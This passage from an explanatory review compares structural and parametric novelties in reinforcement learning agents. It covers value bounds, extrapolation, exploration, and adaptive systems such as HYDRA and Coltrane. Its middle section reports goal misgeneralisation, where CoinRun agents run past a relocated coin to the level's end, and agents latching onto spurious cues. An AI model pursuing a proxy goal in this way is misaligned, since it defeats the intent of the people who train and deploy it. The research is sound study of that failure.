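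The experiment would also need many separate novelties of each kind. Thousands of episodes with one new wall and one new friction value would give precise estimates of the effects of that wall and that value, but little evidence about structural and parametric novelties in general. Even the same type of change can have widely varying effects. In the study by Srivastava and colleagues, new surface materials lowered average success from 96% to 87% in one house and from 90% to 32% in another.

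## Why would a structural change do more damage?

The direct comparisons suggest that a novelty hurts performance most when it makes the agent's usual choice wrong. A structural change might do that more often than a parametric one. It might also introduce inputs unlike any in the agent's training, objects the agent cannot represent, or a new solution the agent no longer explores enough to find. Researchers have proved some parts of this explanation and measured others, but some remain conjecture. Most of these mechanisms also apply to parametric changes.

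### One corridor, two changes

Suppose an agent has learned to walk along a corridor to a goal five steps away. Each attempted step fails with probability $p$ and leaves the agent where it was. The goal is worth 1, and every attempt multiplies that value by a discount factor of 0.9. With $k$ steps left, the value $V_k$ satisfies

$$V_k = 0.9\big[(1-p)\,V_{k-1} + p\,V_k\big], \qquad V_0 = 1$$

Solving for $V_k$ and repeating the result over five steps gives

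$$V_5 = \left[\frac{0.9(1-p)}{1-0.9p}\right]^5$$

With $p = 0.1$, the value is about 0.56. If the whole floor becomes more slippery and $p$ rises to 0.3, the value falls to about 0.48. The agent loses 14% of its return, but its regret is zero. The short route is still the best, because any longer route has the same slippery floor.

If $p$ stays at 0.1 but a wall blocks the corridor, the frozen policy walks into the wall forever and its return falls from 0.56 to 0. A nine-step detour would earn about 0.35, so that much of the loss is regret and the remaining 0.21 was unavoidable.

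This example shows that a structural change can do far more damage than a parametric one, but not that it usually does. If the same wall had been built beside the corridor, the agent would have performed just as well.

### What the simulation lemma guarantees

The simulation lemma limits how much the value of a fixed policy can differ between two environments. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Kearns and Singh with the first proof, in 2002. Researchers normally use the lemma to work out how far an inaccurate model could mislead an agent, but it applies equally well to an environment before and after a novelty, as long as the states and actions stay the same. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives it in this form:

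$$\big|V^\pi_{\text{old}}(s) - V^\pi_{\text{new}}(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P\,V_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest change in reward for any state and action, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest total absolute change in next-state probabilities for any state and action. For example, if $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance of moving falls by 0.2 and the chance of staying put rises by the same amount, so $\varepsilon_P = 0.4$. $V_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the value of any state. It is normally the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$, but the proof works with any valid upper bound, so $V_{\max}$ can be 1 in the corridor, where no state is worth more than that.

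| Change to the corridor | $\varepsilon_P$ | Actual loss | Limit from the lemma | Tightest possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| A wall blocks the route | 1.8 | 0.56 | 8.1 | 0.89 |

For the smallest change, the lemma guarantees that the agent keeps at least 0.47 of its original 0.56. It guarantees nothing for the other two changes, because the loss it allows is at least the full 0.56.

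Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the limit grows so fast. The usual proof allows a fresh error of size $\varepsilon_P$ at every step, and after enough steps these errors add up to more than the total probability available. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two environments still overlap. At least a share $1-\varepsilon_P/2$ of the overlap survives each step, so it shrinks towards zero but never goes below it. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

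$$\big|V^\pi_{\text{old}}(s) - V^\pi_{\text{new}}(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_P/2)}$$

The last column of the table scales this limit to the corridor's maximum of 1. No general limit based on the same quantities can be lower, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of environments that reaches it. In the old environment, the agent stays in one state forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step. In the new one, the agent sometimes moves from that state to another that gives no reward and has no exit.

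A small numerical change in a leak of this kind can greatly reduce a state's value. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state that leaks on 0.1% of steps is worth about 91. If the rate rises to 1.1%, its value falls to about 48, because the agent faces the higher risk at every step and can never undo a leak.

The lemma is proved, but it doesn't separate structural from parametric changes. A new wall often shifts almost all the probability at one state, while a slip probability can change by any amount. But $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest shift at any state, so a wall in a corner the agent never visits counts as much as one across its path. In a deterministic simulation like CartPole, even a slight change in gravity moves the pole to a slightly different next state, and $\varepsilon_P$ then takes its maximum value of 2, however close the old and new next states are. Lobel and Parr mention other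 results based on the distance between next states, which suit smooth physics better.

### When a number crosses a threshold

A numerical change can also change which action is best. If the corridor has the nine-step detour from the start and only the short route gets more slippery, while steps on the detour still fail one time in ten, the detour can become the better choice.

| $p$ on the short route | Value of the short route | Value of the detour | Regret for keeping to the short route |
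|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 1 (blocked) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The best choice switches at about $p = 0.52$. The wall is the case $p = 1$, and a parametric change with $p = 0.9$ does almost as much damage. The altered payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma had a similar threshold, since their order mattered far more than their size.

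Just past the threshold, keeping the old route loses very little value because the two routes are worth nearly the same. This follows from the simulation lemma. In an environment with finitely many states, a small enough change in the probabilities can only slightly change the value of any policy, so regret has to build up gradually. Adding a wall skips the intermediate stages. This gives some support to the view that structural changes are more dangerous, but only in comparison with parametric changes that happen a little at a time, because a novelty that takes $p$ straight from 0.1 to 0.9 also skips those stages.

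### Unfamiliar states

A novelty can leave the agent with a policy that suits the old environment. It can also take the agent into situations unlike any in its training, where its neural network has to extrapolate.

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu et al., 2020) proves that the output of such a network approaches a straight line as inputs move beyond the training data in any direction from the origin. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks under idealized training, but the paper's experiments showed the same behaviour in networks of various depths and widths. Suppose such a network learns $x^2$ from examples between −3 and 3, and its output continues beyond $x = 3$ with a slope of about 6. At $x = 6$ it will predict roughly 27 instead of 36, and at $x = 30$ roughly 171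 instead of 900.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the cause. A ReLU network fits its data by joining many flat pieces together. Beyond the range of the training data, there is nothing to make it form new pieces, so the outermost ones extend indefinitely. The network computes its output there the same way it does for familiar inputs, so nothing in the calculation indicates that the result is a guess.

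With images and text, the output may drift towards a constant instead. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets. They found that as inputs got further from the training data, predictions tended to move closer to the best single answer the network could give without using the input. They traced this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's built-in constants determine the output. The pattern had exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

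For a network trained on squared error, that single answer is the average of its training targets. A deep Q-network that behaved this way would estimate each action's value as roughly its average in training, so it would keep choosing whichever action had been best on average. This is a conjecture, because Kang and colleagues did not test agents that act over many steps.

A trained agent can fail in unfamiliar states even when the environment has not changed. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots. They had one agent start a run and another take over partway through. They used only the starting agent's better runs, so that the second agent took over in a state from which success was possible. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot, PPO agents normally failed 3.9% of the time, but they failed 81.6% of the time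 when they took over from other PPO agents. Each agent had learned to balance by holding the robot's upper body in a particular posture, and many could not recover from another agent's posture.

Extrapolation failure is well documented, but it isn't specific to structural change. A parametric change such as stronger gravity can throw a robot into an unfamiliar posture, just as a new obstacle can. Some structural changes also involve no unfamiliar input at first. When a different key starts to open a door, the agent can walk up to the door with the old key and see exactly what it saw in training. The network then picks the action that was right under the old rule, without having to extrapolate.

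### Objects and actions the agent cannot represent

A policy receives an encoding of the world, such as an image or a list of object positions. If $e(s)$ is the encoding of state $s$, then any policy $\pi$ that relies on the current encoding alone must satisfy

$$e(s) = e(s') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\cdot \mid e(s)) = \pi(\cdot \mid e(s'))$$

If the encoding lists the positions of keys and doors but not walls, adding a wall does not change the encoding, so the agent behaves as it did before. An agent with memory might detect that it has stopped moving, but the encoding does not show the cause. Actions are limited in the same way, since a policy that chooses among five actions cannot choose a sixth.

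Designers sometimes leave spare inputs for new objects, as NovelGym does, but these do not help a frozen policy. Ordinary training changes each weight in a network in proportion to the input it multiplies, so if an input is always zero in training, its weights never receive a useful update. When a new object sets that input to 1, those weights feed more or less arbitrary numbers into the rest of the network. Xu and colleagues found a related problem in experiments with networks that had learned a simple linear function. The networks extrapolated poorly if one of their inputs had been constant throughout training.

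An encoding can also leave out something that mattered little in training. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained agents on Atari images that showed only the moving objects. In River Raid, this hid the river. The agents still scored about 7,900 to 8,200 in the normal game, slightly more than the 7,849 scored by an agent that saw ordinary images. When the researchers straightened the river, the agents that could not see it scored between 2,705 and 2,932, while the agent that saw ordinary images scored 6,689.

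Images avoid the hardest form of the limit because a new object changes some pixels, but the agent still has to learn what those pixels mean. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues let a model-based agent explore an empty arena for 500,000 steps and then placed a magenta ball near the centre. The agent was rewarded only for exploring, yet it took ten times as long to touch the ball as it did when the ball was there from the start. Animals, by contrast, investigate an object sooner if it appears in a place they already know.

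After tens of thousands of steps with the ball in view, the agent's world model still could not represent the ball properly. The agent trained that model on random samples from its past experience. If it kept all of that experience, only about 2% of the samples would come from the changed arena 10,000 steps after the ball appeared. Changing how the agent chose the samples removed most of the delay, which is good evidence that the large share of old experience had caused it.

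The strict limit follows from logic alone, and it is the mechanism most specific to structural change. A parametric novelty keeps the same objects and actions, and even an unobserved number like gravity usually affects quantities the agent observes. Some parametric changes are still undetectable, as when a sensor reads no higher than 10 and so cannot distinguish 12 from 20. Old experience, by contrast, can outweigh new experience after any kind of change.

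### Cues that no longer predict reward

An agent may earn high rewards in training by relying on something that merely accompanies success. In Atari Pong, trained agents often use the height of the opponent's paddle as a cue to the ball's height, so their performance can collapse when the opponent stops moving. In the study by Blüml and colleagues, an agent given ordinary images won the normal game 21–0 but lost by an average of about 4 points when the opponent stood still as the ball approached. An agent given images with the background removed still won by 20 points under the same change, so the first agent's loss came from what it had learned.

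Goal misgeneralisation is when an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles.

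The success rate alone can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference suggests that most of the coins the standard agent got happened to lie on its route.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the part of the PPO agent that estimates future reward. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. When they made the end wall passable, the estimates peaked just before the wall, but the agent carried on through the wall every time it got there. The part that estimates reward and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different cues, neither of which was the coin.

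It is hard to predict which cue an agent will adopt. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a larger experiment with coloured shapes in mazes, in which shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents' choices were still consistent enough that a single score per object for each agent correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-back pairs. Agents trained on one goal and then another also kept some attraction to the features of the first, so an agent may continue to pursue an old goal after it has started learning a new one.

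*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training can leave such a mistake in place. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the cue and the true goal call for different behaviour in only 0.5% of training levels. An agent that follows the cue everywhere loses at most 0.005 on average. If training ends once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible return, it can end with that agent, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

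In their experiments, agents followed the cue until levels that separated it from the true goal made up about 10% of training in two environments and 1% in a third. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough, so no single threshold holds for every task. Spreading the coins over a small area can also be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level then coped with coins in any position. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied language-model agents that learned by reinforcement when to use a tool, and found that misleading cues in the prompt largely lost their effect once their correlation with the task fell below about 80%.

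An agent's own behaviour can create a misleading cue. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. Their agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must walk to the goal of the same colour. Once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its position tells it which goal to choose, and it can ignore the signal. When the researchers added ice that made a PPO agent slide from one path to the other, it could no longer choose the correct goal, even though every square was familiar. As the agent trained in the normal maze, its score in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as it settled into its routine.

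*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives an even simpler example. An agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and must reach the centre, and each starting point has its own background colour. The colour perfectly predicts the right move if the agent only takes the best route, but visiting the other ends of the cross against each background removes that link.

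Reliance on misleading cues is among the best-measured mechanisms, but parametric changes can expose it too. Moving the coin is a parametric novelty under the working definitions, and so is moving the goal in a grid world. A structural change might break several cues at once, since a new object or rule can alter many relationships, but no experiment has compared how many cues each kind of change breaks. A structural change that leaves the agent's cue intact may do no harm.

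### Too little exploration to find the new solution

Exploration affects recovery, but not the immediate drop in a frozen policy's performance. At the start of training, an agent tries many different actions. As it improves, it settles on the ones that work and tries others less often. The deep Q-networks in *Bad Habits*, for example, acted completely at random at first and stopped making random choices after 20,000 steps.

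Suppose a trained agent picks its preferred action 97% of the time and each of three others 1% of the time. If a detour requires four particular 1% choices in a row, the agent will find it about once in 100 million attempts. An agent that picked among the four actions at random would find it about once in 256. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the chance shrinks when a new solution differs from the old one in several places.

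Continued learning can partly solve this problem if the old route is blocked. The agent stops receiving its reward, its estimate for the old action falls, and other actions become more attractive. If a better route opens instead, nothing prompts the agent to look for it. In the corridor with $p = 0.1$, a new three-step shortcut would be worth 0.71. The agent would keep earning 0.56, so its performance would not drop, but it would have a regret of about 0.15.

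Balloch's experiments fit this explanation. In one grid world, lava became harmless after training, which opened a shorter path to the goal. The agent found this path and raised its score above the earlier level with some exploration methods, but never found it with others. Dreamer, the model-based agent, also missed the shortcut in a similar test, where it could keep using its old route. When harmless lava became dangerous instead, so that the old route hurt the agent, Dreamer adapted fully, and faster than PPO. Balloch averaged the Dreamer results over only three runs.

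Researchers have measured this failure mainly with structural changes, but it probably depends on how much the agent's behaviour has to change. When the short route in the corridor becomes so slippery that 90% of steps fail, the agent needs the same detour as it does after the wall appears, and is just as unlikely to find it. A small parametric change often requires only a slightly different action, such as a harder push from a robot's leg, and the small random variations that remain in a trained policy may be enough to find it. Agents would then recover faster from such changes, but this part of the explanation is conjecture.

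### Is distance from training what matters?

Alternatively, the type of change may matter less than how much the new environment differs from what the agent experienced in training. An extreme value of gravity could then do more damage than a new wall, especially if the agent had trained in many mazes.

The relay experiment is strong evidence for this view, because the agents failed in an environment with no structural or parametric change. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) also reports that a network's predictions got worse as its inputs moved further from the training data. If this view is right, parametric changes seem mild mainly because agents have often trained on similar values.

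But how much an agent loses also depends on how much error the task tolerates, not only on how unfamiliar the situation is. In the relay experiment, the states reached by different agents hardly overlapped for any of the four robots, yet the PPO agents controlling Ant, a four-legged robot, failed only 3.5% of the time when they took over from one another. Four legs make a robot hard to knock over, so an unfamiliar state did little harm. The network in *On Interpolation Formulas* likewise did fairly well on seven of the ten printed digits after training on handwritten ones, and poorly on the other three.

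The choice of distance measure also matters. When a different key opens the door, the agent sees the same images as before and only the result of using the key has changed, so a measure based on images would give a distance of zero. A measure that included the results of actions would detect the change, but it would also detect a uniformly slippery corridor, where the old route is still the best. *Bad Habits* poses another difficulty, because its agents had probably visited the troublesome squares early in training, before they settled into a routine. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later study of the same problem, separates unfamiliar routes through the same environment from changes to its rewards, observations or dynamics. An agent can fail on an unfamiliar route even when none of these has changed.

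Weltevrede and colleagues found that experience can help an agent in unseen layouts even if it doesn't help the agent solve its training tasks. They added a small share of random moves to the stored experience of a deep Q-network that was learning to cross four connected rooms. The network then performed slightly better in unseen layouts and almost the same in the training layouts. The random moves probably weakened misleading cues, although they also made the network's value estimates less accurate.

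Researchers could test the two views by varying training and novelty separately. One group of agents would train in many mazes with a single slip probability, and another in a single maze with many slip probabilities. Both groups would then face new walls and new slip probabilities. If the damage depends on distance from training, the first group should cope better with the new walls and the second with the new slip probabilities. If structural changes are harder in themselves, the new walls should do more damage to both groups, even after allowing for how much harder the walls make the task.

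## What helps an agent cope with a structural novelty?

A frozen policy that fails because of a structural novelty will keep failing. To recover, the agent has to replace its old behaviour with one that works, and the simplest way to do this is to continue training. Other methods give the agent a model of its environment that it can check and correct, or train it beforehand on environments with varying rules. The agents that have recovered fastest are those whose designers supplied the most knowledge, but that knowledge also limits which changes they can handle.

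### Continued training and exploration

Continued training requires no description of the environment or of what changed. The agent keeps learning from its rewards, so in principle it can find any solution that its inputs and actions allow, but this can take a very long time. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of two eight-by-eight grid worlds and counted the steps that agents needed to get within 5% of their final performance. They tested PPO, the model-based agent DreamerV2 and their own method, WorldCloner, over three runs each.

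| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe, opening a shortcut | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly, closing a shortcut | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

Agents that adapted all ended with about the same performance, so the methods differed mainly in how quickly agents adapted. After the lock changes, repeated failures gradually make a PPO agent less likely to choose the yellow key, but its rewards don't improve until it picks up the blue key, takes it to the door and tries it.

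The shortcut caused a different problem, because the old route still worked. PPO and WorldCloner did not react for more than 25,000 steps, until small random variations in their behaviour took them onto the lava. DreamerV2 had not found the shortcut after 2.5 million steps. It trains its policy entirely on simulated experience, and its world model kept predicting that lava was deadly because the agent never stepped on any.

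More exploration can help, but the best kind depends on the change. Balloch tested eleven exploration methods and found that some of their features helped with many kinds of novelty, while others helped only with particular ones. An engineer who doesn't know what will change therefore can't choose the best method in advance. Exploration can also hurt performance while nothing has changed, since an agent that keeps testing whether lava is still deadly will usually die. One way to limit this harm is to have the agent explore more only after it detects a change.

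### Detecting a change from prediction errors

A wrong prediction from a world model can reveal that a rule has changed, but it is hard to decide how large the error must be to signal a change. Tuning a fixed threshold normally requires examples of novelties, or at least some idea of what they will look like.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid a fixed threshold by comparing several of DreamerV2's own predictions. DreamerV2 compresses each situation into a short code, $z_t$. It can estimate this code from its memory of earlier steps, $h_t$, from the current image, $x_t$, or from both. The method raises no alarm as long as

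$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t \mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t \mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t \mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0,x_t)\big]$$

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $h_0$ is a blank memory. The left-hand side measures the agent's surprise, or how far the new image moves its estimate from what it predicted from memory. The right-hand side measures how much the image helps an agent that remembers nothing.

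In an example with invented numbers, the image moves the agent's estimate by only 1 in normal play, so surprise is 1. The estimate would be off by 10 without memory or the image, and by 3 with the image alone. The limit is the difference, 7, and surprise is below it, so the agent raises no alarm. Then the door fails to open. The agent predicted an open door from memory, but the image shows a closed one, and surprise rises to 9. If the limit is still about 7, the agent raises an alarm.

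Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method on an agent that had learned to unlock a door in a six-by-six grid. Four of the changes were invisible until the agent acted, such as a key that became too heavy to pick up or a door that stayed shut even with the key. Four others were visible, such as a missing door. The frozen policy took 50,000 steps in each changed environment. *Do World Models Already Have Built-In Anomaly Detection?*, a 2025 ICML paper by Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, later reported that the method detected changed transitions more effectively than two earlier approaches, one based on an ensemble and the other on image reconstruction errors.

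Detecting a novelty from failed predictions is meant to halt the agent safely so that an operator can decide what to do. An alarm can prevent further damage, but it does not restore performance. The agent also has to experience the change before its predictions can fail, so this detection would not have helped DreamerV2 find the shortcut across the lava.

Watching rewards is simpler but misses more. The planning agent HYDRA uses a neural network to predict the reward for each shot in Angry Birds. The prediction error was tested as a way to tell changed levels from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds and 0.86 when a magician turned objects into pigs, but only about 0.53 for a storm, an object that teleported birds and a new kind of block.

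Surprise can also come from temporary noise. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026), Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues used a world model's surprise to reduce the effect of noisy observations on the agent. This is nearly the opposite of treating surprise as a sign that the model needs correcting. If an agent responds to every surprise in the same way, it will either miss new rules by dismissing them as noise or keep changing a correct model because it mistakes noise for novelty.

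### HYDRA: repairing the numbers in a model

HYDRA, the system described in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, plans with a written model of its environment. Separate parts of the model describe, for example, how a bird flies and how it collides with a block, so the agent can correct one part and keep the rest.

One of its tests makes the cart ten times heavier in the three-dimensional version of CartPole. The repair cycle works as follows:

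1. HYDRA plans a series of pushes and predicts where the cart and pole will be after each one.
2. It makes the pushes, records what happens and calculates an inconsistency score.
3. If the score is above 0.009, it looks for a repair by adding or subtracting fixed amounts from numbers in the model. The cart's mass changes in steps of 1 and the pole's length in steps of 0.1.
4. It simulates the same pushes with each altered model and recalculates the score. The search favours models that fit the observations well and need few changes.
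5. When the score falls below 0.009, HYDRA adopts the altered model and uses it to plan.

The inconsistency score is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \gamma^{\,i}\,\big\|s_i^{\text{observed}} - s_i^{\text{predicted}}\big\|$$

where $n$ is the length of the recorded run. The factor $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps because small errors accumulate over time even when the model is right.

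In one run, the search raised the cart's mass from 1 to the correct value of 10, which lowered the score to 0.0068. Searching over combinations of changes took 19 seconds. A faster version, which assumed that every novelty has a single cause and changed only one number at a time, took 1.34 seconds.

HYDRA returned to nearly perfect performance in as few as six episodes. A deep Q-network that kept learning needed about 300 episodes to reach about 40%. This shows how much a good model helps, but HYDRA also started with more knowledge. It had accurate equations and a list of numbers that included the cart's mass, while the network had to learn everything from experience.

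One episode may not give an agent enough evidence to find the right repair. When the pushes became four times as strong, HYDRA sometimes chose a wrong value first and corrected it after later episodes. Recovery also took longer in Angry Birds, where the model is less accurate. After gravity increased, the agent did not recover until the 28th episode of a 30-episode trial, about 20 episodes after the change.

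All these changes are parametric. In CartPole, HYDRA's search can adjust 14 numbers, including gravity, masses and the strength of each push. No combination of these numbers can model blocks that attract the pole, another novelty in the same test environment. HYDRA could detect that its predictions were wrong and keep searching, but the correct model would not be among its candidates.

HYDRA has a cruder method that can help with some structural changes. In one Angry Birds novelty, hitting the lower pig makes a wooden platform collapse, and the falling blocks protect the other pig. HYDRA normally aims at the lower pig first, but after repeated failures it moves that pig to the end of its task list, without identifying why the order matters. Its success rate then recovered to around 50%, limited because the pig on the platform is hard to hit. A version that could not reorder its tasks failed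 completely.

### Coltrane: searching for a new rule

*An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, by Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, describes Coltrane, a system that plays Monopoly and a version of Minecraft. Coltrane can revise its knowledge of rules and layouts as well as numbers. This knowledge has several layers. For dice, the bottom layer contains individual rolls, the next contains the probability of each number, and the one above describes the type of die. If a single die shows an 8, Coltrane rejects the idea that its highest number is 6. A loaded die takes longer to identify, because Coltrane needs enough rolls to rule out chance.

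One test of Coltrane stretches Boardwalk, normally the last space before Go, over ten spaces. Coltrane cannot inspect the board and learns only from where players land. Suppose a player on the space before Boardwalk rolls a 4. On a normal board the player would land on Community Chest, two spaces past Go, but here the player lands on Boardwalk. None of Coltrane's existing hypotheses explains this, so it generates new ones by making small edits to its model of the board. One new hypothesis is that Boardwalk has swapped places with Community Chest, and another is that the board has extra Boardwalk spaces.

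Coltrane keeps multiple explanations at once, sometimes thousands, and prefers those that need the fewest changes. It continues playing while it gathers evidence. If another player rolls a 9 from the same space and also lands on Boardwalk, the swap no longer fits, but a Boardwalk at least nine spaces long explains both moves.

Coltrane then plans with the revised board using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible moves in simulated games and explores the promising ones further. It also recalculates how much income each property should bring. A player can now jump over Boardwalk only by rolling an 11 or 12 from the space before it, or a 12 from Park Place. Almost everyone who comes round the board will therefore land on Boardwalk, so it is worth far more than before.

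Coltrane typically identified this change within four games. It won 61 of 100 four-player games with novelty handling on and 39 with it off.

Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) describe the later version of the system in *Coltrane*. It works on ordinary program code that describes how the environment changes from one state to the next, and searches for small changes to that code that explain what it observes. They designed it to need only a natural description of the environment, so nobody has to anticipate particular novelties, and they report that it can restore performance to its earlier level or higher.

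Outside evaluators also tested the earlier version on novelties they kept secret from its designers. In Monopoly, it won 50% of games before a novelty and 52% after. In the Minecraft task, it made a pogo stick in only 34% of games after a novelty.

The designers' tests suggest why the second task was harder. Coltrane detected all eight of their Minecraft novelties perfectly, and it adapted well when an axe made trees easier to cut or trees produced more logs. But its score fell to zero when fences surrounded the trees, because it moved using the game's teleport command, which could not deal with the fences. Its score also fell to zero when the outer wall's blocks changed type. That change should have been harmless, but the planner seems to have run out of time because there were so many new objects to form hypotheses about. A frozen policy that ignored the wall might have done better.

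### WorldCloner, RAPid-Learn and NAPPING

WorldCloner learns its model, a set of rules, instead of receiving one from its designers. Each rule gives the conditions under which an action has a certain effect. When the agent first opens the door with the yellow key, WorldCloner creates a rule that applies only to that situation. If it sees the same effect elsewhere, it broadens the conditions to cover both cases. If a rule predicts the wrong effect, it splits the rule to exclude the exception. WorldCloner treats two failed predictions in a row as a novelty and turns learning back on.

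This lets the agent correct a rule after a single observation. The policy is still a neural network, and it then trains on 60% real and 40% simulated experience. With more simulated experience, the policy did not fully recover.

Even so, WorldCloner needed 980,000 steps to adapt to the new key. One failed attempt can show that the yellow key no longer works, but not that the blue key now does. The agent can't simulate the new solution until it has tried the blue key and learned the rule. WorldCloner still adapted with fewer real steps than PPO after all three changes, and for the new key it needed 1.6 million policy updates, compared with DreamerV2's 382 million.

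RAPid-Learn limits learning to the part of a plan that failed. If an agent making a pogo stick can no longer extract rubber because it needs to place a tap first, it uses reinforcement learning to reach a state from which its planner can continue, rather than relearning the whole task. It then stores what it learned for future plans. Goel and colleagues found that this needed less experience than standard ways of transferring a learned policy. Learning starts only when a plan fails, so a new shortcut that leaves the old plan intact doesn't trigger it.

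*Rapid Open-World Adaptation by Adaptation Principles Learning* (Xue, Nikonova and colleagues, 2023) describes NAPPING, which makes similarly local changes to a trained deep reinforcement learning policy. NAPPING keeps the old policy where it still works and learns replacement actions for groups of similar situations where the policy fails. Agents using it adapted rapidly in CartPole, two other small tasks and Angry Birds. It suits novelties that require different choices among the agent's existing actions, but it does not add new actions.

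These methods differ in what they can create after a change:

| Method | What it can create or change | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training | Any policy its inputs and actions allow | Add an input or an action |
| HYDRA | The values of listed numbers and the order of tasks | Write a rule for a new kind of object |
| Coltrane | New rules, layouts and actions made from small edits | Find a change that its edits cannot express, or that takes too long to reach |
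| WorldCloner | New rules about when actions work | Describe something missing from its list of features |
| RAPid-Learn | A learned way past a failed step | Notice a better plan when nothing fails |
| NAPPING | Replacement actions in particular situations | Invent an action |

Coltrane and WorldCloner can produce structure that was not in their original models, but they build it from parts their designers supplied. For example, WorldCloner receives the colour, type and position of each object directly from the simulator. If a door started to open only for keys of a certain weight, WorldCloner could not write the correct rule, because weight is not one of its features. Boult's argument that every generator of novelties must leave some out also applies to generators of repairs.

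### How much does it help to know what changed?

Holder and colleagues report that characterising a novelty did little to improve adaptation in SAIL-ON. This is surprising if agents fail because they have the wrong model of their environment. Some of Coltrane's Monopoly results show how it can happen:

| Change | Kind | Games needed to identify it | Wins out of 100, handling off | Wins out of 100, handling on |
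|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boardwalk and Park Place swap positions | Structural | 2 | 45 | 40 |
| Rent on Virginia Avenue rises tenfold | Parametric | 2 | 45 | 48 |
| Players roll one die instead of two | Structural | 100 | 52 | 59 |
| Red properties cost a quarter as much and charge ten times the rent | Parametric | 2 | 43 | 64 |
| Boardwalk takes up ten spaces | Structural | 4 | 39 | 61 |

Coltrane quickly identified the swapped properties but won slightly fewer games, either by chance or because it played worse. Knowing about the swap helps little because the two properties are close together and belong to the same set. The last two changes, one parametric and one structural, made particular properties far more valuable, so knowing about them affected what the agent should buy. They were the only two of the 11 changes tested that produced a statistically clear improvement on their own.

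It also helps if the description of the change is specific. HYDRA can make a better plan when it learns that the cart now weighs ten times as much, but an agent that learns only that a change belongs to SAIL-ON's "interaction" type still doesn't know how to respond.

Singh and colleagues found that giving language-model agents an exact description of the change recovered 71.7% of the lost success on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. This does not contradict the SAIL-ON result, because Singh and colleagues chose changes that made a successful strategy fail, so the information was always relevant, and they gave it to the agents before the task began. An agent that has to discover the same information itself may use most of its attempts doing so.

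### Recognising, diagnosing and revising

Singh and colleagues changed the tasks with software called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). If AGNI makes a folder read-only, for example, an agent can still succeed by restoring write permission.

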